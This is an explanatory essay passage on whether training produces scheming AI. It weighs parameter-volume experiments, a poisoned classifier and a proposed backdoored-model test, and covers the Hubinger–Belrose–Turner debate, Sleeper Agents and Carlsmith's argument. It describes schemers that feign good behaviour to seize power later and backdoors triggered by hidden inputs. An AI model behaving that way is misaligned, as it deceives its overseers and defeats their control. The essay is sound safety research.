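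The gap may still shrink with much more data. With 10,000 images, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* found that random weights did slightly better. But that experiment used a different kind of network and the infinite-width approximation, so its result isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Running the random walk on much more data would be hard, because the longest run, for the wider network with 600 images, already took 645 hours.

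Width also seems to matter, because three results suggest that SGD improves relative to random sampling as networks get wider. The wider network had the largest gap between training and random sampling in all four comparisons with 300 or 600 images. Peleg and Hein found that width helps SGD more than it helps guessed networks, and Yang and colleagues found that the high-entropy advantage is smaller in wide networks. The main contrary evidence is again the Gaussian-process comparison, in which infinitely wide random networks closely matched SGD.

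### Volume around a single trained network

The methods described so far cover all the settings that fit a training set. Scherlis and Belrose instead measured the region around one trained network in which behaviour stays almost identical. This gave their figure of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M.

They counted two models as almost identical if the KL divergence between their probabilities for the next piece of text, averaged over 20 text samples, was at most 0.01. For a yes-or-no choice, this limit is roughly the difference between a 50:50 split and a 57:43 split. They included only settings that can be reached in a straight line from the trained network without crossing the limit. This leaves out distant settings that compute the same function, such as those with the units in another order, but such symmetries rarely affect comparisons between functions.

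The figure depends heavily on the limit. Scherlis and Belrose found that, for small limits, the volume is roughly proportional to the limit raised to the power of half the number of parameters. For a model with 31 million parameters, a limit ten times as strict would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10^15,500,000. That changes the exponent by only 4%, but the change could easily exceed the difference between two models, so they should be compared using the same limit.

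The experiment closest to the dispute about scheming used an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. Scherlis and Belrose trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to give wrong answers on a separate set of images, a technique from Goldstein and colleagues. At the end of training, the region around the poisoned network was smaller than the region around the normal one, even when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

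However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning at first only slowed the network's learning. Volume tends to shrink as a network learns, so a network that has learned less tends to have a larger volume. Later, the poisoned network overfitted and its volume fell below the other's. A larger volume can therefore mean that a network has found a simpler solution or just that it has learned less. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare networks with similar training loss.

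The volume estimates are also uncertain. They are in effect lower bounds, very unlikely to be much too large but possibly far too small. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close the results are to the true volumes, even with their improved method. Lower bounds can't show which of two volumes is larger, because a volume of at least 10^−120 could still be larger than one of at least 10^−100. The poisoned network's estimated volume was smaller both with and without the improvement, which is reassuring, but both versions of the method could underestimate an irregularly shaped region by more than a regular one.

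### What carries over to language models and reinforcement learning

The finding most likely to hold in other settings is that functions have very unequal volumes and that these differences affect training, since it appears across several kinds of network and optimiser. The experiments give much less support for using volumes to calculate the odds of particular outcomes. With small training sets, SGD reliably found solutions that random sampling would almost never find, and Yang and colleagues found that SGD often missed the solutions with the most volume.

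Size is one obstacle to applying these results to large language models. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* states that it does not aim to model large-scale training, and its biggest network had about 152,000 two-valued weights. Another obstacle is that most of these experiments consider only networks with no training errors. A language model can't reach that point when it learns to predict text, because the same words can continue in many ways. Researchers would have to choose a level of loss instead, and which class has more volume may depend on that level.

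The volume of the final region also doesn't capture the order in which a network learns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that image classifiers first relied on simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel, and only later on more complex patterns. Pythia models similarly learned the frequencies of single words and word pairs early. This might happen because simple functions have more volume, or because they reduce the loss fastest. If what a network learns first affects what it learns next, training could be much more likely to end in one region than in another of equal volume.

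Reinforcement learning resembles these experiments even less. Each experiment evaluated all its networks on one fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning a model's actions affect which situations it encounters, so the data differs from model to model. We could still define the volume of parameter settings that earn a high average reward in a given environment, but none of these studies measured it. For a language model, reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained network instead of random weights.

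The results for small training sets, if they apply at all, suggest that the optimiser could matter more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A single reward for a long answer gives a model less information than the correct next word at every position. In that respect, reinforcement learning may be more like training on 30 images than on 10,000. This is only an analogy, and none of the experiments tests it.

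### Deceptive networks

The most useful measurement for the dispute about scheming would compare the volumes of deceptive and honest networks that do equally well in training, but none of the experiments described here does this. Scherlis and Belrose say only that they hope their estimators can eventually help detect scheming and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

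The poisoned classifier is a poor stand-in for a schemer. It had to give wrong answers to many unrelated images, and storing those answers takes a lot of information, which leaves fewer weights free to vary. A backdoor might need only a short rule for recognising its trigger and another for what to do next, so it could reduce the volume in parameter space by much less.

A backdoored language model would be a better test, since researchers can build one on purpose and know its trigger. At least one text sample would have to contain the trigger. Otherwise, the region around the backdoored model would include settings that had lost the backdoor, and the estimate would mix the two kinds of network. If one of 20 equally long samples contained the trigger and the limit on the average difference were still 0.01, a setting could differ from the original by at most 0.2 on that sample. Losing the backdoor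 would probably change the model's output by more than that, so those settings would fall outside the region. With a real schemer, researchers wouldn't know which text to include.

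## What each level of counting implies about schemers

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger compares models that do well in training to three Christian figures. A Christ does what God wants because he shares God's values. A Martin Luther does it because he follows the Bible. A Blaise Pascal, the schemer, cares about something else but behaves well because he expects punishment otherwise. Hubinger counts essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to copy God's values exactly. He counts more Luthers, because they can point to different but equivalent Bibles, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal.

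He then turns these counts into bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick out a class of models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 2^100 models, including one Christ, 2^10 Luthers and 2^60 Pascals. Picking out the Christ takes 100 bits, a Luther 90 and a Pascal 40. If all models are equally probable, training is 2^50 times as likely to produce a Pascal as a Luther.

When a listener asked whether "model" meant a network's behaviour or its parameters, Hubinger said he usually meant either weights or functions over all inputs. He said that several implementations can give the same function, but that the mapping was "pretty close" to one-to-one. If every function had about the same number of parameter settings, it wouldn't matter which he meant. But in the experiments with seven-input networks, the estimated probabilities of functions differed by dozens of orders of magnitude,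 so one kind of model could easily outnumber another when we count functions but not when we count parameter settings.

### What each side says it is counting

In the 2024 comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose took the counting argument to be about functions, grouped by the goals they correspond to. She considered this the strongest reading because it at least makes clear why there might be more schemers than saints. She thought the claim that more parameter settings produce schemers was empirical and could easily be false.

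Hubinger replied that he had never believed in counting functions, and apologised if his talk had suggested otherwise. In the same discussion he said his argument was about parameterisations, algorithms and infinite bit strings. These descriptions are compatible if he treats programs as a simplified model of networks, which is roughly how he explained it.

Alex Turner objected that "only one saint" makes no sense for parameters. He also said he had discussed the post's ideas with dozens of people, and none had mentioned an argument about strings of bits. Hubinger granted that little careful formal work on deceptive alignment had been written up, and said he was now more optimistic about settling the question with experiments.

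Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, defended Hubinger's account of what earlier writers had meant. Those writers had used terms such as "bits" and "complexity in terms of the world model", which fit measuring the length of a description better than counting functions. Belrose asked whether those were arguments about simplicity rather than counting. But Greenblatt called the written arguments very hand-wavy and thought Hubinger had made substantial errors in the talk.

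The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither thinks counting functions directly is a good way to predict what training produces. Hubinger would be happy to count over a network's actual parameter space but thinks nobody understands it well enough, and Turner said this was basically his position too. Belrose would also work with parameters, weighted by the initialisation distribution, but she wouldn't call this a counting argument because it doesn't use the principle of indifference.

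They did disagree about whether a count of functions is well defined. Hubinger said it generally isn't. Turner pointed out that one can define the set of functions that a given network can represent and that label every training example correctly. Greenblatt agreed that this was a valid formalisation, though he called it "extremely cursed". Turner is right about this narrower point, because a network with finitely many settings can represent only finitely many functions. One can give each of them the same probability, but that would still be a bad prediction.

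### Four versions of the argument

Each version needs a premise that carries a lead at its own level through to the networks that training produces. For goals, the argument runs:

1. Among the goals with which a model could get high reward, far more make it a schemer than a non-schemer.
2. Training may favour the average non-schemer goal over the average schemer goal, but not by enough to cancel this lead.
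3. So training will probably produce a schemer.

The second premise is about multiplicities, weighted by how often training reaches each parameter setting. If there are a million schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, the average schemer goal only has to be more than a millionth as probable as the average non-schemer goal. This can be harder to satisfy than it looks, because dividing schemer goals more finely, like splitting paperclips into steel and brass ones, makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the second harder. Carlsmith and others have argued for the first premise, assuming that scheming is a good strategy, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence for the second.

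For functions, the argument needs more steps:

1. Training data fixes a model's outputs only on the inputs that come up in training.
2. Among the functions that fit this data, more belong to schemers than to non-schemers.
3. The schemers' functions don't have preimages so much smaller that this cancels their lead.
4. Training reaches parameter settings roughly in proportion to their volume.
5. So training will probably produce a schemer.

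The third premise has no direct support, and the overfitting parody shows how badly a premise of this kind can fail. The second premise also has a problem, because most functions that fit the data belong to neither class. Suppose 1,000 possible screens never come up in training, and the model can make one of two moves on each. Then 2^1,000 functions fit the training data. Even if there were a million schemer goals, each with its own function, schemers would account for about one function in 2^980. Almost all the others would make moves with no pattern outside training and pursue no goal.

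A plain count of functions therefore predicts erratic behaviour, which is a different failure from scheming. Belrose's reading avoids this prediction by considering only functions that correspond to goals. But if we keep only those functions and group them by goal, we are counting goals again.

A commenter asked Hubinger whether his objection to counting functions also undermines arguments from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent reason to seek the same things, such as power. He said that one can make a valid counting argument there too, but that it has to be about algorithms. The algorithm version of the argument for scheming looks like this:

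1. A model's algorithm consists of some planning machinery and a goal.
2. A prior over algorithms, such as one that favours short programs, is a good enough guide to what training produces.
3. Under this prior, the schemers' algorithms have more total weight than the non-schemers'.
4. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose suspected that Hubinger relied on three further claims: that there are determinate facts about which algorithm a network runs, that these algorithms resemble Boolean circuits or Turing machines (idealised computers) rather than neural networks, and that one can count them separately from both the network and its function. She rejects all three. The first is doubtful even for very small networks, since Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for a network that computes XOR.

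However, the argument may not need determinate algorithms. We could treat a program as a description of a function and use its length to estimate how much of parameter space the function fills. We would then need evidence that functions with shorter descriptions fill more of parameter space. The seven-input experiments support this for strings of 128 zeros and ones, but no such evidence exists for anything as complicated as a planner with a goal.

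For parameter settings, the argument is short:

1. Among networks that do equally well in training, schemers have more probability under the initialisation distribution than non-schemers.
2. Training picks among these networks roughly in proportion to that probability.
3. So training will probably produce a schemer.

The experiments comparing random and trained networks gave mixed evidence on the second premise. Nobody has measured the quantities in the first. The commenter's guess that a random superintelligent network would almost never be friendly was about all parameter settings, but that premise concerns only those that do well in training.

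Belrose and Pope give reasons to expect the opposite of the first premise. They say deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming involves. They also say networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed.

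The point about depth is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can spread a long chain of reasoning over many steps. The point about subtle signs is stronger, because training rewards language models for responding to small changes, such as the word "not", but does not reward a schemer for being ready to seize power. Carlsmith objects that a schemer may be less of an exception than it seems, since it pursues the same goal before and after the opportunity to seize power arises. Whether the change in its behaviour counts as small or large depends on how a network represents that behaviour, which nobody knows.

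Greenblatt offers an argument for expecting schemers. To do well in training, a model may need to compute a quantity that tracks its reward almost perfectly, but it needs only one. It probably also computes many predictions about the distant future. A random weighted sum of the network's activations would therefore be much more likely to depend mostly on long-run outcomes than to match the reward almost exactly. If the model's goal were based on a random internal quantity, it would then tend to be long-term.

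This has the advantage of counting things inside a network instead of goals described in English. But training doesn't attach goals to internal quantities at random. Early on, before a model understands that it is in training, a goal that tracks reward would raise its score, while a goal about the distant future generally wouldn't. Greenblatt assumes that the model has a separate place for its goal and must deliberately aim at high performance, and he accepts that one could reasonably dispute these assumptions.

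### Counting by the length of a description

The algorithm version is the easiest to quantify. Hubinger's formal model starts with a machine that reads a program one bit at a time, where each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A particular program of n bits then has a probability of 2^(−n), so shorter programs get more weight.

Belrose objected to calling this "indifference", because no distribution can give every infinite string the same probability and still add up to 1. Random bits do give every infinite string the same probability, but that probability is zero, and only finite prefixes have positive probability. The two agreed on the mathematics, and Belrose conceded that the dispute might be about terminology. Her more serious objection is that neural networks are nothing like this machine.

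Suppose a model's program consists of machinery and a description of the model's goal. A schemer's machinery takes m_S bits and a non-schemer's takes m_A. The computer running the program has to detect where the goal description ends, so no complete description can be the beginning of another. For example, the descriptions 0, 10 and 11 satisfy this rule, and their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if each bit is a fair coin flip. By Kraft's inequality, the probabilities for any list that satisfies the rule, however long, add up to at most 1.

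If each schemer goal has a description of some length ℓ, the schemers' total share is

2^(−m_S) × (sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all schemer goals) ≤ 2^(−m_S)

If there is one intended goal and its description takes L bits, the non-schemers' share is

2^(−m_A) × 2^(−L) = 2^(−m_A − L)

Dividing the first by the second gives

odds of schemer to non-schemer ≤ 2^(L + m_A − m_S)

The number of schemer goals doesn't appear in this limit. If there are 2^20 schemer goals of 20 bits each, their probabilities add up to 2^20 × 2^(−20) = 1, which already reaches the limit. With 2^40 goals of 40 bits each, the sum is still 1. Schemers save up to L bits because their goal can be anything, but any extra machinery they need adds m_S − m_A bits.

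| Length of the intended goal (L) | Odds with 10 bits of extra machinery | Odds with 40 bits of extra machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 billion |
| 30 bits | 1 million to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 50 bits | 1 trillion to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

These are the highest odds of a schemer that the model allows, after rounding. For a 30-bit goal, increasing the extra machinery from 10 bits to 40 lowers the maximum odds from 2^20 to 2^(−10). The dispute therefore depends on the lengths of the goal and the extra machinery, and nobody knows either length.

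In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, written after GPT-5's release in 2025, Steven Byrnes treats counting schemer goals as equivalent to favouring a program that takes its goal from random bits. The calculation also supports this view, because the weights of all the goals add up to 1, the same as the weight of a zero-bit goal description. A reviewer who had praised the post's comparison with overfitting lowered their rating of the post from +9 to +1 because of this comment.

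The equivalence also shows how a shortcut from Hubinger's talk, estimating the size of a class from its simplest member, can fail. If we took one of the 2^20 schemer goals as the simplest member, we would give the class a weight of 2^(−20) instead of 1, which is off by a factor of about a million. The shortcut works here only if we also allow programs that leave the goal blank.

### How long is the extra machinery?

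Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires matters more than the simpler goals it allows. Byrnes replies to this kind of objection that we should look at what a powerful AI system already has. Most programs can't deceive anyone or make long-term plans, but a system that runs a company would have to plan well whether or not it schemed. If both kinds of model contain the same planner and the same knowledge of their situation, the difference between m_S and m_A could be small. By the same reasoning, Byrnes thinks counting provides negligible evidence of doom if some other reason rules out scheming by a system that understands its situation.

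His reply covers the program's length but not its running time. A schemer has to keep track of both what is true and what it is pretending, and it has to do this repeatedly. If a prior halves a program's weight whenever its running time doubles, a schemer that takes 10% longer loses only a factor of 1.1, which is small next to the odds in the table. But if the network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer and the task uses all of it, the schemer would do the task worse and might be ruled out completely. Byrnes accepts that running time counts against deception, though perhaps only by an infinitesimal amount.

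Hubinger cites the *Sleeper Agents* experiment as evidence that training won't remove deceptive reasoning merely because it is unnecessary. The researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger, then gave them safety training. Small models lost the hidden behaviour, but large ones kept it. Turner replied that the researchers had trained this behaviour directly, so the result is weak evidence about deceptive reasoning that a model develops in pursuit of some other goal. The experiment suggests that large networks can retain the extra machinery once they have it, but it doesn't measure how likely training is to produce that machinery.

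### How long is the intended goal?

The length L depends on what the model already knows. Describing honesty from scratch could take a huge number of bits, but a model that already has the concept could point to it, and pointing to one of a billion equally accessible concepts takes about 30 bits. This is why Greenblatt stresses that earlier writers measured complexity "in terms of the world model".

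Belrose and Pope raise the deeper problem that "simple" has no fixed meaning. If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely goals, a short description implies a high probability, but only because we built the probabilities into the language. We then can't use our everyday sense of simplicity to work out L. Carlsmith suggests measuring simplicity by the number of parameters the network uses to encode an algorithm, though he leaves open exactly how to measure this.

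Even with such a measure, the calculation would have to be very precise. Forty bits is only two and a half 16-bit parameters, so to know whether the odds were above or below even, we would have to compare the lengths of two planning systems to within a few parameters, in networks that may have a trillion.

### Who rejects the assumptions

The formula assumes that a goal is a separate part of the model. Belrose and Pope reject this, for the reasons covered in "From algorithms to goals". Turner thought Hubinger's symbols only made intuitions look formal, and one of the intuitions he listed was that a network can be divided into such parts. If schemers and non-schemers store their goals in different ways, or if a goal is spread across the habits that serve it, we can't add the length of the goal to the length of the machinery.

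Hubinger's model also assumes that there is only one intended goal. A commenter pointed out that many objectives might track reward closely enough to do well in training without leading to deception. Hubinger agreed that his model was a simplification, but argued that simple models can be useful even though they are wrong. With 1,024 acceptable goals of 30 bits each, the non-schemers' weight rises by a factor of 2^10, the same effect as reducing L from 30 to 20. In the terms of Hubinger's talk, models with these goals would be Luthers, so his own example allows for several of them.

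The limit also favours schemers by assuming that nearly every random description gives a goal that leads to scheming. Many random goals might concern only the present moment, make no sense, or give the model no reason to seek power. If only one in a million led to scheming, the schemers' share would fall by a factor of about 2^20. Suppose L is 30 and the extra machinery takes 10 bits, so that the limit on the odds is about a million to one in favour of a schemer. If there are also 1,024 acceptable goals and only one in a million random goals leads to scheming, the odds become about a thousand to one against.

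Belrose's main complaint is about the random bits. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, so it doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he could easily restrict the model to programs of a fixed size and that his criticism didn't depend on the details. This is true of his narrower claim, that a learner with a bias towards short programs would generalise instead of overfitting. But it doesn't establish that goals and machinery are weighted in real networks as they are in the formula.

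The formula depends on the exact strength of the bias. Kraft's inequality limits the total weight to 1 when each extra bit halves the weight. If weight instead falls as 2^(−0.8 × length), the weaker bias from "From parameters to functions", then 2^40 schemer goals of 40 bits each have a total weight of 2^40 × 2^(−32) = 2^8, and a longer list of longer goals would have more. With L at 30 and 40 bits of extra machinery, the odds become 2^8 × 2^(−8), or even, instead of 1 to 1,000. The number of goals matters again because the weights fall too slowly to offset it.

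Belrose proposed using a model of real networks instead, such as the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks with random weights, corrected for training and finite width. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the kind of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Belrose told him to make that argument, since she had never seen it made. Neither the 2024 exchange nor the later comments include such an argument.

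### Carlsmith's argument without a level

Carlsmith doesn't say which level his hazy argument counts at. Greenblatt reads it as a loose argument that applies to some extent under many different assumptions about training. The argument relies on the premise that we don't know which goals training favours and have no strong reason to think it favours those of non-schemers. Carlsmith made this premise explicit in his reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, and it takes the place of a premise about multiplicities.

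How much the count matters depends on how uncertain we are about how strongly training favours non-schemer goals. Suppose there are 2^20 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and training favours the average non-schemer goal over the average schemer goal by a factor of 2^x, where x is unknown and is negative if training favours schemer goals. Schemers are then more likely overall whenever x is below 20.

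If x is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 40, this happens 75% of the time. If x could be anywhere from −200 to 200, it happens 55% of the time. Without any lead in goals, both figures would be 50%. So a lead of a million to one adds 25 percentage points if we know the biases of training fairly well, but only 5 if we know very little about them. The even spread for x is an assumption, but any very wide spread centred near zero would give a similar result. With a spread that wide, most of the worry comes from not knowing what training favours rather than from the number of goals.

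This fits Carlsmith's conclusion that schemers deserve substantial weight, not near certainty. It also helps explain why he is unpersuaded by the comparison with overfitting. He returns to Bob, whose city has mostly Chinese restaurants, and adds 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. If we learn that Bob played golf instead of going to the cinema, then counting misled us about his leisure, but Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about where Bob eats.

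He thinks neural networks' success at generalising would count against schemers only if we could name a property that explains this success and that schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers might be simple too. Belrose and Pope answer that the hazy argument still spreads probability over an ill-defined set of "ways" to become a schemer, and that researchers who reasoned like this about overfitting were wrong.

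The dispute continues in the later comments, where one commenter wrote that, under any reasonable prior, networks that generalise in unwanted ways vastly outweigh those that generalise as intended. The reviewer asked why this didn't rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and helpful assistants. The reviewer also pointed to the agent that learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes.

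Byrnes thinks the coin agent is a poor guide to a more capable one, because a model that understood its situation would fetch the coin whatever its final goal was.

All these counts also leave out the route that training takes. Hubinger's talk treats high path dependence, in which different training runs can produce very different models, as a separate case. Carlsmith describes two arguments for scheming that consider the route. In one, a model develops a long-term goal before it understands its situation, and starts to scheme once it does. In the other, training moves a model that already understands its situation to the nearest goal that earns the highest reward. If schemer goals are common, one of them may well be nearest, but the number of goals far from the model's current one doesn't matter.
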